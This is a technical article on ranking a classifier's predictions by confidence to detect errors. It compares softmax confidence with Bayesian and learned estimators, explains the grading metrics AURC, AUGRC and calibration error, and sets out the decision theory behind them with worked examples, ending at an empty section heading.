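# Softmax confidence against Bayesian uncertainty estimators in failure-detection benchmarks

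## Failure detection, softmax confidence and the scores used to grade detectors

Failure detection means ranking a classifier's predictions by confidence so that a user can filter out the wrong ones. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might assign a retina scan to a stage of disease, or a film review to "positive" or "negative". Different research communities call the task misclassification detection, failure prediction or selective classification, but they all need a confidence score, which is any number that comes with a prediction and should be higher when the prediction is correct.

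The confidence score that takes the least computation is the largest probability in the network's output, which classification already produces. Most alternatives take more. Many are Bayesian methods, which use a distribution over plausible network weights instead of the single set that ordinary training produces. Others add a component that learns to predict errors. Researchers have built a series of benchmarks to test whether the extra computation leads to a better ranking of errors, and the results depend a good deal on the metric used.

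### Silent failures and the threshold

A silent failure is a wrong prediction that goes unflagged. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a diagnostic model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should hand them to a human.

The usual safeguard is a threshold $\tau$ on a score. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines this rule using a classifier $m$, which returns a label for the input $x$, and a function $g$, which gives it a numeric score. If $g(x) \ge \tau$, the system outputs the label. If not, it withholds the label, and in a clinic the case would go to a doctor. A silent failure is a wrong label with $g(x) \ge \tau$.

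Suppose a classifier makes five predictions with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, and the ones at 0.90 and 0.55 are wrong. A threshold of 0.7 keeps the first three. It rejects the error at 0.55 but also the correct prediction at 0.60, and it keeps the error at 0.90, which is a silent failure. Raising the threshold to 0.92 rejects both errors but keeps only one prediction. Coverage, the share of predictions kept, is 3/5 at the first threshold and 1/5 at the second.

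Teams normally set $\tau$ on held-out validation data to meet a requirement, such as withholding no more than 20% of cases or letting no more than 5% errors remain. This procedure needs only the order of the scores, since their absolute values affect only the value of $\tau$.

### Softmax and the 2016 baseline

A neural classifier with $K$ classes ends in $K$ raw numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

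$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is $\max_k p_k$, the softmax probability of the class the network predicts. Some papers call it the maximum softmax response, or MSR. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the MSP is 0.67. Computing it takes no extra training or passes through the network.

However, the MSP is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. Doubling those three logits leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the MSP to 0.87. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed much of the overconfidence of neural networks to the fast growth of the exponential in the softmax. As an illustration, they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average MSP was 91%.

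They then showed that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can help detect errors even when its value is misleading. They split each test set into correct and wrong predictions and measured how well the MSP separated the two groups, mainly using the failure AUROC. This is the chance that a random correct prediction gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The failure AUROC was 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The wrong predictions on those datasets had a mean MSP of 86%, 80% and 66%. Wrong predictions on digits were therefore still very confident on average, though less so than correct ones. Results on text were similar, with a failure AUROC of 82% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and 96% for tagging parts of speech in newspaper prose.

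Hendrycks and Gimpel also proposed an alternative, an auxiliary network that assessed how well the classifier could reconstruct its input, which beat the MSP on some tasks but not others. They intended the MSP as a baseline for others to improve on. Many later works date their paper to 2017, when it appeared at a conference. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and still described the MSP as a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

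### Estimators that average over many networks

Ordinary training produces one set of weights $\theta$. A Bayesian treatment asks for a probability distribution over weights given the training data, the posterior, and averages the predictions of all the networks in it. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network, so practical methods draw a handful of plausible weight settings $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ and average their softmax outputs:

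$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \theta_t)$$

The largest entry of $\bar p$ is again a confidence score. The methods differ in where the weight settings come from.

**MC dropout.** Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at every step. MC (Monte Carlo) dropout keeps doing this at test time, runs the same input through the network $T$ times and averages the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) justified the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* by showing that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model made of stacked random functions. The paper's appendix (2015) derives the result for networks of any depth and with any non-linearity, provided that dropout comes before every weight layer. The method therefore needs a network with dropout layers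 and $T$ passes per prediction, and Jaeger and colleagues used $T = 50$.

**Deep ensembles.** Here the $\theta_t$ are separate networks, each trained from scratch. The method, proposed by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, needs no change to the architecture, but five members require five training runs and five forward passes per prediction. Averaging also tends to make the classifier more accurate, which complicates every comparison with a single network because the ensemble changes which predictions are wrong as well as how confident they are.

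**Laplace approximation.** This method places a normal distribution around the weights $\hat\theta$ of a trained network, $\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, H^{-1})$, where $H$ approximates the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the training objective curves at $\hat\theta$. Where the objective is flat, many weights are plausible and the distribution is wide. The distribution is fitted after training, so the method can be applied to an existing network. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) lists no increase in inference time for the Laplace approximation in its table of practical requirements.

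**SWAG** extends stochastic weight averaging, which takes the mean of the weights that a network passes through late in training. It fits a Gaussian around that mean, with a covariance that combines a diagonal matrix and a low-rank one, both estimated from the same trajectory. One then samples several networks from the Gaussian and averages their predictions with the formula above. Bernhardt and colleagues list its drawbacks as a special training procedure, more computation in training and slower prediction.

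Once there are several softmax outputs, the MSP of their average is only one way to turn them into a score. Another is **predictive entropy**,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k ,$$

which is zero when one class holds all the probability and largest when all classes share it equally. Its negative serves as the confidence. Entropy works on a single softmax output too, at no cost, and with only two classes it ranks predictions exactly as the MSP does, since each is a function of the same one number.

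**Mutual information** needs the samples. It is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

Suppose two networks each assign probabilities to two classes. If both output (0.5, 0.5), the average output and each individual output have entropy 0.69, so the mutual information, which is the difference, is zero. If one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but the individual entropies are zero and the mutual information is 0.69. The literature therefore associates the average of the individual entropies (the expected entropy) with aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data, and mutual information with epistemic uncertainty, which lies in the model. Using mutual information for failure detection raises a concern, because when all the networks give even odds on an input, the prediction will be wrong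 about half the time even though the mutual information is zero.

### Scores from extra components and internal features

A different line of work drops the averaging and aims at errors directly.

**ConfidNet**, by Corbière and colleagues, is a small regression network that takes a trained classifier's internal features and predicts the true class probability $p_{y}(x)$, the softmax value that the classifier gave to the correct class $y$. This probability can be computed during training, when $y$ is known; at test time the network's prediction is used in its place. It is a sensible target because it cannot exceed 0.5 when the classifier is wrong. ConfidNet needs a second round of training, which in Jaeger and colleagues' CIFAR set-up took 200 epochs (passes over the training data) plus 20 of fine-tuning.

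**Deep Gamblers**, by Liu and colleagues, is based on portfolio theory. The classifier has an extra output $r$, a reservation, besides its $K$ classes, and trains on the loss $-\log(p_y + r/o)$. Probability placed on $r$ always adds to the sum inside the logarithm, but only $1/o$ as much as probability placed on the correct class, so reserving probability on hard inputs lowers the expected loss. The confidence is $1 - r$. The method requires training the classifier with this loss, from the start or after a warm-up, and tuning $o$. Jaeger and colleagues tried four to seven values per dataset.

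**The DeVries and Taylor branch** also changes training. It is a second output branch that produces a number $c$ between 0 and 1. The loss is computed on the blend $c\,p + (1-c)\,y$, where $p$ is the network's prediction and $y$ is the correct answer written as a vector, so a lower $c$ mixes in more of the correct answer. A penalty proportional to $-\log c$ discourages this, so training favors a low $c$ only on inputs where the blend reduces the loss by more than the penalty adds. The penalty's weight has to be set.

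**Trust Score**, by Jiang and colleagues, involves no gradient training. It stores where the training examples lie in the space of the network's penultimate layer, and for a new input computes

$$\frac{\text{distance to the nearest example outside the predicted class}}{\text{distance to the nearest example in the predicted class}} .$$

A ratio above 1 means that the input is closer to its predicted class than to any other. Fitting takes little compute, but each prediction requires a search through the stored examples.

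The benchmarks also use a few other scores. The maximum logit score is $\max_k z_k$, taken before softmax cancels the overall magnitude of the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, allowing for how widely the features spread. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) replaces softmax with distances to class centres. DOCTOR computes $g = \sum_k p_k^2$ and uses $(1-g)/g$ to score the likelihood of error. With two classes, this score gives the same order as the MSP, as entropy does.

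### Grading a detector

Failure AUROC is easiest to compute by counting the pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction in which the correct one has higher confidence. The threshold example has three correct predictions (0.95, 0.80, 0.60) and two wrong ones (0.90, 0.55), which make six pairs. The correct prediction's confidence of 0.95 exceeds both wrong ones, while 0.80 and 0.60 exceed only 0.55. The failure AUROC is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67.

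Failure AUROC can rise when the classifier gets worse. Suppose that another network produced the same five confidences but also got the prediction at 0.60 wrong. It would have two correct predictions and three errors, and the correct prediction would have the higher confidence in 5 of the 6 pairs. Failure AUROC would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 because the added error is easy to detect. This was Jaeger and colleagues' main objection to the measure, since dropout and special losses alter the classifier, so each method is effectively tested on a different set of correct and wrong predictions.

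As an alternative, they preferred the risk-coverage curve from the selective classification literature. It shows how coverage and selective risk, the error rate among the predictions kept, change as the threshold falls.

| Lowest confidence kept | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 0.80 | correct | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
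| 0.60 | correct | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 1.0 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

AURC, the area under this curve, is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, and lower is better. The plain mean of the five values is (0 + 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.25 + 0.4)/5, about 0.297. Jaeger and colleagues define AURC with a trapezoid sum, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and gives about 0.257 here. On a test set of thousands, the two methods give nearly the same result. Papers often multiply AURC by 1,000, so 0.297 would appear as 297. Some also report excess AURC, which is AURC minus the lowest value any ranking could reach with the same number of errors (0.13 here, with both errors ranked last).

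The last column of the table belongs to a newer measure. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk answers the question of a patient whose case has already passed the filter: how likely is this accepted prediction to be wrong? To judge the whole system they use the generalised risk, the share of all cases that are both wrong and kept. The denominator stays at five throughout. The area under that curve is the AUGRC, and the trapezoid rule, starting from zero risk at zero coverage, gives

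$$0.2 \times (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.16 .$$

For plain right-or-wrong errors they also derive a closed formula from accuracy and failure AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

With an accuracy of 0.6 and a failure AUROC of 2/3, this again gives 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. A perfect ranking would leave only the second term, and random scores would give 0.20. For the network that also failed at 0.60, AUGRC worsens from 0.16 to 0.22 and AURC from 0.297 to 0.387, so both penalize the lost accuracy that failure AUROC rewarded.

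AURC and AUGRC differ in how heavily they penalise confident errors. Swapping the outcomes at 0.95 and 0.90, so that the most confident prediction is wrong, raises AURC by 0.20, while swapping those at 0.60 and 0.55 raises it by only 0.05. Either swap raises AUGRC by 0.04. Traub and colleagues regard AURC's steep penalty for the most confident errors as a flaw, because a handful of them, some caused by labelling mistakes in the test data, can dominate the average. The two measures can therefore rank different methods first.

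Bernhardt and colleagues avoided risk-coverage curves for the same reason that Jaeger and colleagues adopted them, which is that the curves reflect accuracy as well as the quality of the confidence score. An ensemble that makes fewer mistakes gets a lower curve even if it is no better at recognising them. Bernhardt and colleagues instead reported failure AUROC and the share of errors accepted when the threshold accepts 80% of correct predictions. Both choices are defensible, since AURC and AUGRC measure the performance of the system a hospital would install, while failure AUROC measures the quality of the score. Judging whether the MSP ranks errors as well as an ensemble does requires looking at accuracy alongside either kind of metric.

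### Calibration is a separate matter

A score is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with observed accuracy, so that of all predictions made at 0.8, about 80% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

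$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the running example, bins of width 0.2 put 0.55 and 0.60 in one group, 0.80 in a second, and 0.90 and 0.95 in a third. The gaps between mean confidence and accuracy are 0.075, 0.2 and 0.425, and the ECE is 0.24. Replacing every confidence $c$ by $0.9 + 0.1c$ puts all five between 0.95 and 1 and raises the ECE to 0.376. The order of the confidences does not change, so failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC do not change either.

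Bernhardt and colleagues applied the same transformation to 10,000 simulated predictions. The ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.45, while the failure AUROC stayed at 0.82. Conversely, a classifier that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores cannot rank correct predictions above errors.

They conclude that temperature scaling, a common calibration fix that divides all logits by one constant before the softmax, doesn't affect failure detection. This is exactly true for two classes but only approximately true for three or more. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends on all the competing classes, so scaling can swap the order of a prediction with one close rival class and a prediction with many distant ones. Methods that change training to improve calibration can seriously harm the ranking of predictions by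 confidence. Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, which are popular in work on Bayesian networks, combine ranking and calibration in one number, so a better score on either doesn't establish that errors are easier to detect.

### Errors, shifts and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the MSP both for failure detection, which means identifying wrong predictions, and for out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying inputs from a different source than the training data. Papers have often failed to distinguish the two tasks.

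Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the sources of error with a classifier that tells apes from bears. Some errors occur on ordinary test images, drawn from the same source as the training images (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Others occur under a covariate shift, where the inputs differ from the training data but still belong to one of its classes. Covariate shifts include corruption shifts, such as blur or noise, and sub-class shifts, such as an unseen breed of ape or, in their scheme, images from another hospital's scanner. Under a new-class shift, the input belongs to no class in training, so every prediction on it is wrong. They call such a shift semantic when the context stays similar, as with a photograph of a meerkat, and non-semantic when it does not, as with a house number.

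The filter should reject the meerkat whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs or classification errors. It should accept the unseen ape if the classifier labels it "ape". A detector of unfamiliar inputs gets credit for rejecting that ape as an outlier, even though this discards a correct answer. It also gets credit for accepting a misclassified image from the ordinary test set, because the image is an inlier. Jaeger and colleagues therefore grade detectors against the classifier's actual errors under every shift. For new-class shifts, they also exclude the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images from the ranking, to test whether a score separates unknown classes from correct predictions.

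## Theory: when the largest softmax probability is the right score

How well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) detects failures depends on how closely it tracks the true probability that the classifier's label is correct for a given input. C. K. Chow's 1957 decision-theoretic work on character recognition singled out this probability. His result explains why MSP can be hard to beat even though it needs no extra computation, and where we should expect it to fail.

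### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a withheld label costs $c$ (between 0 and 1) and a correct label costs nothing. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the true probability of class $y$ given the input $x$. Giving the label $y$ then costs $1 - P(y \mid x)$ on average, so the cheapest label is the most probable one. Withholding costs $c$. The best policy gives the label only when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - c .$$

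Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, state the rule in this form and add that nobody can apply it directly, because the true probabilities are unknown. The rule doesn't require their exact values, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers two classes with $c = 0.2$. The decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above $1 - c = 0.8$.

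Few hospitals could put a number on the cost of withholding a label, and teams more often limit errors or the number of withheld cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, treat three versions of the problem: a fixed cost for withholding, the largest coverage under a risk limit, and the lowest risk under a coverage limit. They define a "proper uncertainty score", a single number per input that is enough to build the optimal selection rule.

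Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, reach the same place through hypothesis testing. The most powerful test for telling errors from correct predictions rejects $x$ when the ratio $p(x \mid \text{error}) / p(x \mid \text{correct})$ exceeds a threshold. By Bayes' theorem this ratio equals a constant times

$$\frac{P_e(x)}{1 - P_e(x)},$$

where $P_e(x)$ is the true probability that the classifier's label for $x$ is wrong. The ratio rises with $P_e$, so ranking by $P_e$ gives the fewest accepted errors for any given number of rejected correct predictions. No other function of the input can have a higher failure AUROC for that classifier.

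$P_e$ refers to the label the classifier actually gives. If the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) and the classifier picks the second class, the chance of a correct label is 0.3, even though the largest true probability is 0.7. Chow's formula assumes the classifier always picks the most probable class.

### How log-loss training produces an estimate

Most classifiers train on the log-loss, or cross-entropy, which charges $-\ln p_y$ when the correct class is $y$. Take one input with true probabilities $Q$ and network outputs $S$. The expected loss is

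$$-\sum_k Q_k \ln S_k = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, S),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when $S = Q$ and positive otherwise. The network controls only the second term, so the lowest expected loss comes from outputting the true probabilities. With $Q = (0.7, 0.3)$, an honest output costs 0.61 on average, an overconfident (0.9, 0.1) costs 0.76 and a noncommittal (0.5, 0.5) costs 0.69.

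A loss with this property is called strictly proper. Zhu and colleagues point out that the log-loss is strictly proper, while the focal loss, a variant that gives less weight to easy examples, is not. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) note in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the softmax is the correct function for turning raw outputs into estimates of class probability under the log-loss. The MSP therefore estimates the quantity that Chow's rule thresholds.

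The derivation assumes that the loss is averaged over all possible data and that the network can fit the true probabilities everywhere. A training set is finite, and each image in it usually appears with a single label. A network that fits the whole set can keep lowering its training loss by pushing that label's probability towards 1, even for a blurred image where the label's true probability is 0.7.

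### Two classes and more than two

With two classes, choosing among the MSP, entropy and the DOCTOR score makes no difference. Let the output be $(m, 1-m)$ with $m \ge 1/2$, so that $m$ is the MSP. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $m$ is

$$\frac{dH}{dm} = \ln\frac{1-m}{m},$$

which is negative for $m > 1/2$. The DOCTOR score rests on the sum of squared probabilities, $g = m^2 + (1-m)^2$, whose derivative is $4m - 2$, positive over the same range. As $m$ grows, entropy falls, $g$ rises and the error score $(1-g)/g$ falls. All three put any set of predictions in the same order, and so get the same failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC.

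The proof assumes that the classifier predicts the class with the larger probability. As Bernhardt and colleagues note, the probability of the predicted class equals the MSP in a two-class task only if the decision threshold is 0.5. A screening program might instead call a scan positive when the positive-class probability reaches 0.2. If the network gives a scan a positive-class probability of 0.3, the program calls it positive, and the estimated probability that this call is correct is 0.3, not the MSP of 0.7. Entropy and DOCTOR have the same problem, because they score this call the same as a negative call with an estimated 0.7 probability of being correct.

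With more classes the scores part. Consider two outputs over five classes.

| Output | MSP | Entropy | DOCTOR error score | Chance of error if the output is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 50% |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 40% |

Entropy and DOCTOR rank the first output higher because its probability is concentrated on two classes. The MSP ranks the second higher, which is the right order if the probabilities are true. For a user who needs a correct label, an error is equally bad whether the probability of error is spread over four classes or concentrated in one.

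Entropy would be the right score if mistakes were measured by log-loss instead of a fixed loss per mistake, and if the output matched the true probabilities, because the expected loss would then be the output's entropy. A mismatch adds a KL term to the expected loss, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) accordingly writes the optimal rejector for cross-entropy in terms of the KL divergence between estimated and true class probabilities. Under the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the output and the correct answer, the expected loss of an output that matches the true probabilities is $1 - \sum_k Q_k^2$, and the DOCTOR score gives the optimal order.

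Granese and colleagues read $1-g$ as the chance of error if one drew the label at random from the network's output instead of taking the top class. They also prove that it brackets the true error probability:

$$(1 - \sqrt{g}) - \Delta \;\le\; P_e \;\le\; (1 - g) + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = 2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat P)},$$

where $P$ holds the true probabilities and $\hat P$ the network's. With a perfect network $\Delta$ is zero, and the two outputs in the table get brackets of 0.29 to 0.50 and 0.37 to 0.60. The brackets overlap, so the bound cannot settle which output is riskier. It supports $g$ as a sensible score and does not establish that $g$ beats the MSP. Their second discriminator, $D_\beta$, thresholds $(1-\text{MSP})/\text{MSP}$ and so is the MSP under another name.

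### Why mutual information can misrank errors

Mutual information measures disagreement between the networks in an ensemble, but a prediction can be likely to fail even when the networks agree.

On the first input, both members output (0.5, 0.5), the even-odds case described earlier. The mutual information is zero, but half of such predictions are wrong if the probabilities are true.

On the second input both members favour the same class, one with probability 0.99 and the other with 0.70. Their averaged prediction gives that class 0.845 and has an entropy of 0.431 nats. The members' entropies are 0.056 and 0.611, with a mean of 0.333, so the mutual information is about 0.098. If the averaged probability is correct, the chance of error is 15.5%.

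A filter that rejects inputs with high mutual information discards the second input and keeps the first, the reverse of what Chow's rule prescribes. The MSP of the average output is 0.5 for the first input and 0.845 for the second, so it orders them correctly.

Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and expected entropy. Mutual information alone therefore omits the uncertainty in the data, which can cause a large part of the error on ordinary test inputs. It ranks errors well only where the expected entropy is small or nearly constant across inputs, as it might be if the classes were easy to tell apart and the only hard inputs were unfamiliar ones.

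### Estimated probabilities are not the true ones

The argument so far has assumed that the network's probabilities are the true ones. The bound of Granese and colleagues shows how little a general guarantee offers when they differ. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) and the network's are (0.63, 0.37), a small mismatch in practice. The KL divergence is only about 0.011, yet $\Delta$ is 0.29 and the bracket on the error chance runs from 0 to 0.76, which contains the true value of 0.30. At a divergence of 0.125, $\Delta$ reaches 1 and the bracket covers every value from 0 to 1.

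They add that $\Delta$ should be small when the model generalises well, and support this with an inequality involving the model's average log-loss on new data. The inequality guarantees that $\Delta$ is below 1 on 90% of inputs only if that average is under 0.0125 nats, which is too low to achieve on most tasks where failure detection matters.

The largest softmax probability can still be the right score when a classifier is overconfident, because ranking predictions requires only their order, and overconfidence preserves that order if it inflates every score by the same increasing function. The order can change when the distortion depends on the input. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier is right 90% of the time on one kind of image, where it outputs 0.97, and 80% of the time on another, where it outputs 0.99. It is overconfident on both, and it ranks the kind it gets wrong more often as the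 more reliable. How much other scores can improve on the largest softmax probability depends on how common such uneven distortions are, which is an empirical question.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues prove that the distortion becomes extreme for one large family of networks. A ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. When an input $x$ is scaled up to $\alpha x$, it stays in a single region once $\alpha$ is large enough. The gaps between the logits then grow linearly with $\alpha$, which pushes the largest softmax probability towards 1. With two classes and a logit gap of $2\alpha$, for example, the confidence is 0.88 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.998 at $\alpha = 3$.

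The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have the same coefficients in any region's linear function. Dividing the logits by a temperature only moves the effect farther from the data, and a threshold on the confidence cannot detect it. Networks built on radial basis functions, whose units respond only near stored points, instead tend towards equal probabilities far from the data.

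Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, since pixel values are bounded and an image therefore cannot be scaled without limit. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) build on that point in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They start from the finding that softmax confidence separates unfamiliar from familiar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures, even though it is supposed to carry no information about unfamiliarity. Purpose-built methods typically add only 1 to 5 points.

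Their explanation has two parts. First, training spreads the final layer's weight vectors roughly evenly, one direction per class, which leaves a large low-confidence zone between them. When they froze these vectors in uneven arrangements in a small digit classifier, accuracy stayed near 99.5% but detection of clothing images got much worse. Second, the earlier layers filter for features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image rarely has those features at full strength or in the usual combinations, so its final-layer activations tend to be smaller, and smaller activations flatten the softmax just as a high temperature does.

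The mechanism works only partly, and Pearce and colleagues measured where it fails. They trained a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network) on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The MSP averaged an AUROC of 87.7%, entropy 88.4%, and a density model fitted to the final-layer features 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2 points between entropy and the density model to the softmax, and the remaining 7.4 points below 100% to feature overlap, in which the network maps an unfamiliar image onto the same final-layer features as a training image, so no score computed from those features can tell the two apart. This attribution assumes that the density model is accurate. The unfamiliar images also came from unrelated datasets, which is an easier test than new classes that resemble the old ones. With a network pretrained on a large image collection, every score exceeded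 98% on average.

Part of the 4.2 points comes from overlapping training classes. Inputs from the overlap rightly receive low confidence, which makes them hard to tell from unfamiliar inputs. This low confidence hurts the detection of unfamiliar inputs but is necessary for detecting errors.

### Errors and new classes call for different rejection regions

Zhu and colleagues set out the conflict with a picture of two classes on a line, each a normal distribution with the same variance. For errors the optimal region follows from Chow's rule. For new classes the optimal rule accepts $x$ only when

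$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi},$$

where $p(x \mid \text{in})$ is the density of inputs from the known classes, $p(x \mid \text{out})$ the density of inputs from unknown ones, and $\pi$ the share of known-class inputs.

For example, suppose the two classes are equally frequent, with means $-2.5$ and $2.5$ and standard deviation 1. The true probability of the right-hand class is then $1/(1 + e^{-5x})$. With a rejection cost of 0.1, Chow's rule rejects when the larger probability is below 0.9, which means $x$ is between $-0.44$ and $0.44$. If half of all inputs come from unknown classes, spread evenly from $-10$ to $10$, the density rule rejects everything between about $-0.83$ and $0.83$ and everything beyond $\pm 4.16$.

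Both rules reject the middle, where the classes overlap and few known inputs fall. Zhu and colleagues regard the MSP as a strong baseline for both tasks because of this shared rejection region. Beyond 4.16, the MSP rule accepts every input and the density rule rejects every input, because the MSP there is within about one part in a billion of 1. If an input at 4.5 belongs to a known class, its predicted label is almost certainly right, but a density score rejects it before many inputs near 0.5 whose labels are much less certain.

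Scores designed to find unfamiliar inputs can therefore damage failure detection on ordinary test data. Zhu and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, where the energy score, which sums the exponentials of all the logits and behaves like a density, had a failure AUROC of 84.7%, against 90.1% for the MSP. Both scores used the same classifier, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. A filter that must catch both misclassified images and images from new classes cannot follow either rule alone, and the best compromise depends on how many of each it receives.

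### The gap to a perfect filter

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures the most a better score could gain by comparing a classifier with an oracle that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If overall accuracy is $a$, the oracle's accuracy at coverage $\kappa$ is 1 up to $\kappa = a$ and $a/\kappa$ beyond it. The selective classification gap $\Delta(\kappa)$ is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's accuracy on the predictions it keeps. Averaged over all coverages, this gap equals the excess AURC. In the running example, three of the five predictions are correct, so the oracle has accuracy 1 at coverage 0.6. At that coverage, the given confidences keep two correct predictions out of three, so the gap is 1/3.

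They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

$$\hat\Delta(\kappa) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}} .$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the error that even an ideal classifier would make on the accepted inputs, because their labels are ambiguous.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ should measure how far the trained classifier falls short of the ideal one.
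- $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the test set's size.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ covers imperfect optimisation and shifts between training and test data.

The second term has a flaw as printed. For two classes, 0 and 1, it compares the probability that the prediction is right with the probability that the label is 1. These are equal whenever the classifier predicts 1, so the term vanishes there however bad the prediction is. Suppose a classifier always predicts 1 when the true probability of 1 is 0.1 for every input. At coverage 0.1 the oracle's accuracy is 1 and the classifier's is 0.1, a gap of 0.9, but the first three terms add up to only 0.1, so the bound fails.

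A simpler split, which appears as a step in their proof, holds exactly. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that the classifier's label for $x$ is right, $A$ the accepted inputs, and $A^*$ the same share of inputs chosen by the highest $\eta$. Then

$$\Delta(\kappa) = \Bigl(\text{oracle} - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A^*]\Bigr) + \Bigl(\mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A^*] - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A]\Bigr).$$

Suppose a classifier is right with probability 0.9 on half of its inputs and 0.7 on the other half. At coverage 0.5, an oracle that ranks every correct prediction above every error has an accuracy of 1. The best ranking computable from the inputs has an accuracy of 0.9, and a random ranking 0.8. A better confidence score can recover at most 0.1 of the 0.2 gap between the random ranking and the oracle. Closing the rest requires a better classifier, cleaner labels or more informative inputs. In experiments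 on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, larger networks came closer to the oracle, and the distance from the oracle was greater on the CIFAR images whose labels human annotators disputed most.

Only the second bracket depends on the choice of score, and recalibrating by any strictly increasing function of the confidence leaves it unchanged. Temperature scaling is a partial exception because it can reorder inputs. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, the logits $(-2, -3, -3)$ and $(0, -0.1, -3)$ have MSPs of 0.576 and 0.512 at temperature 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at temperature 3. Their argument that such reorderings are rare because two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures is weak, since a pair stays reordered past the crossing until the curves cross again. Their measurements are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, with three architectures, temperature scaling reduced calibration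 error and left the gap largely unchanged.

They also describe a test for whether any ranking error remains, which is to train a second model to predict, for each input, whether the classifier's label is right. If no such model beats the classifier's own confidence, the ranking is close to the best available. ConfidNet is an attempt at such a model, so beating the MSP would show that ranking error remains, while failing to beat it would be some evidence that little does.

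### What averaging could add

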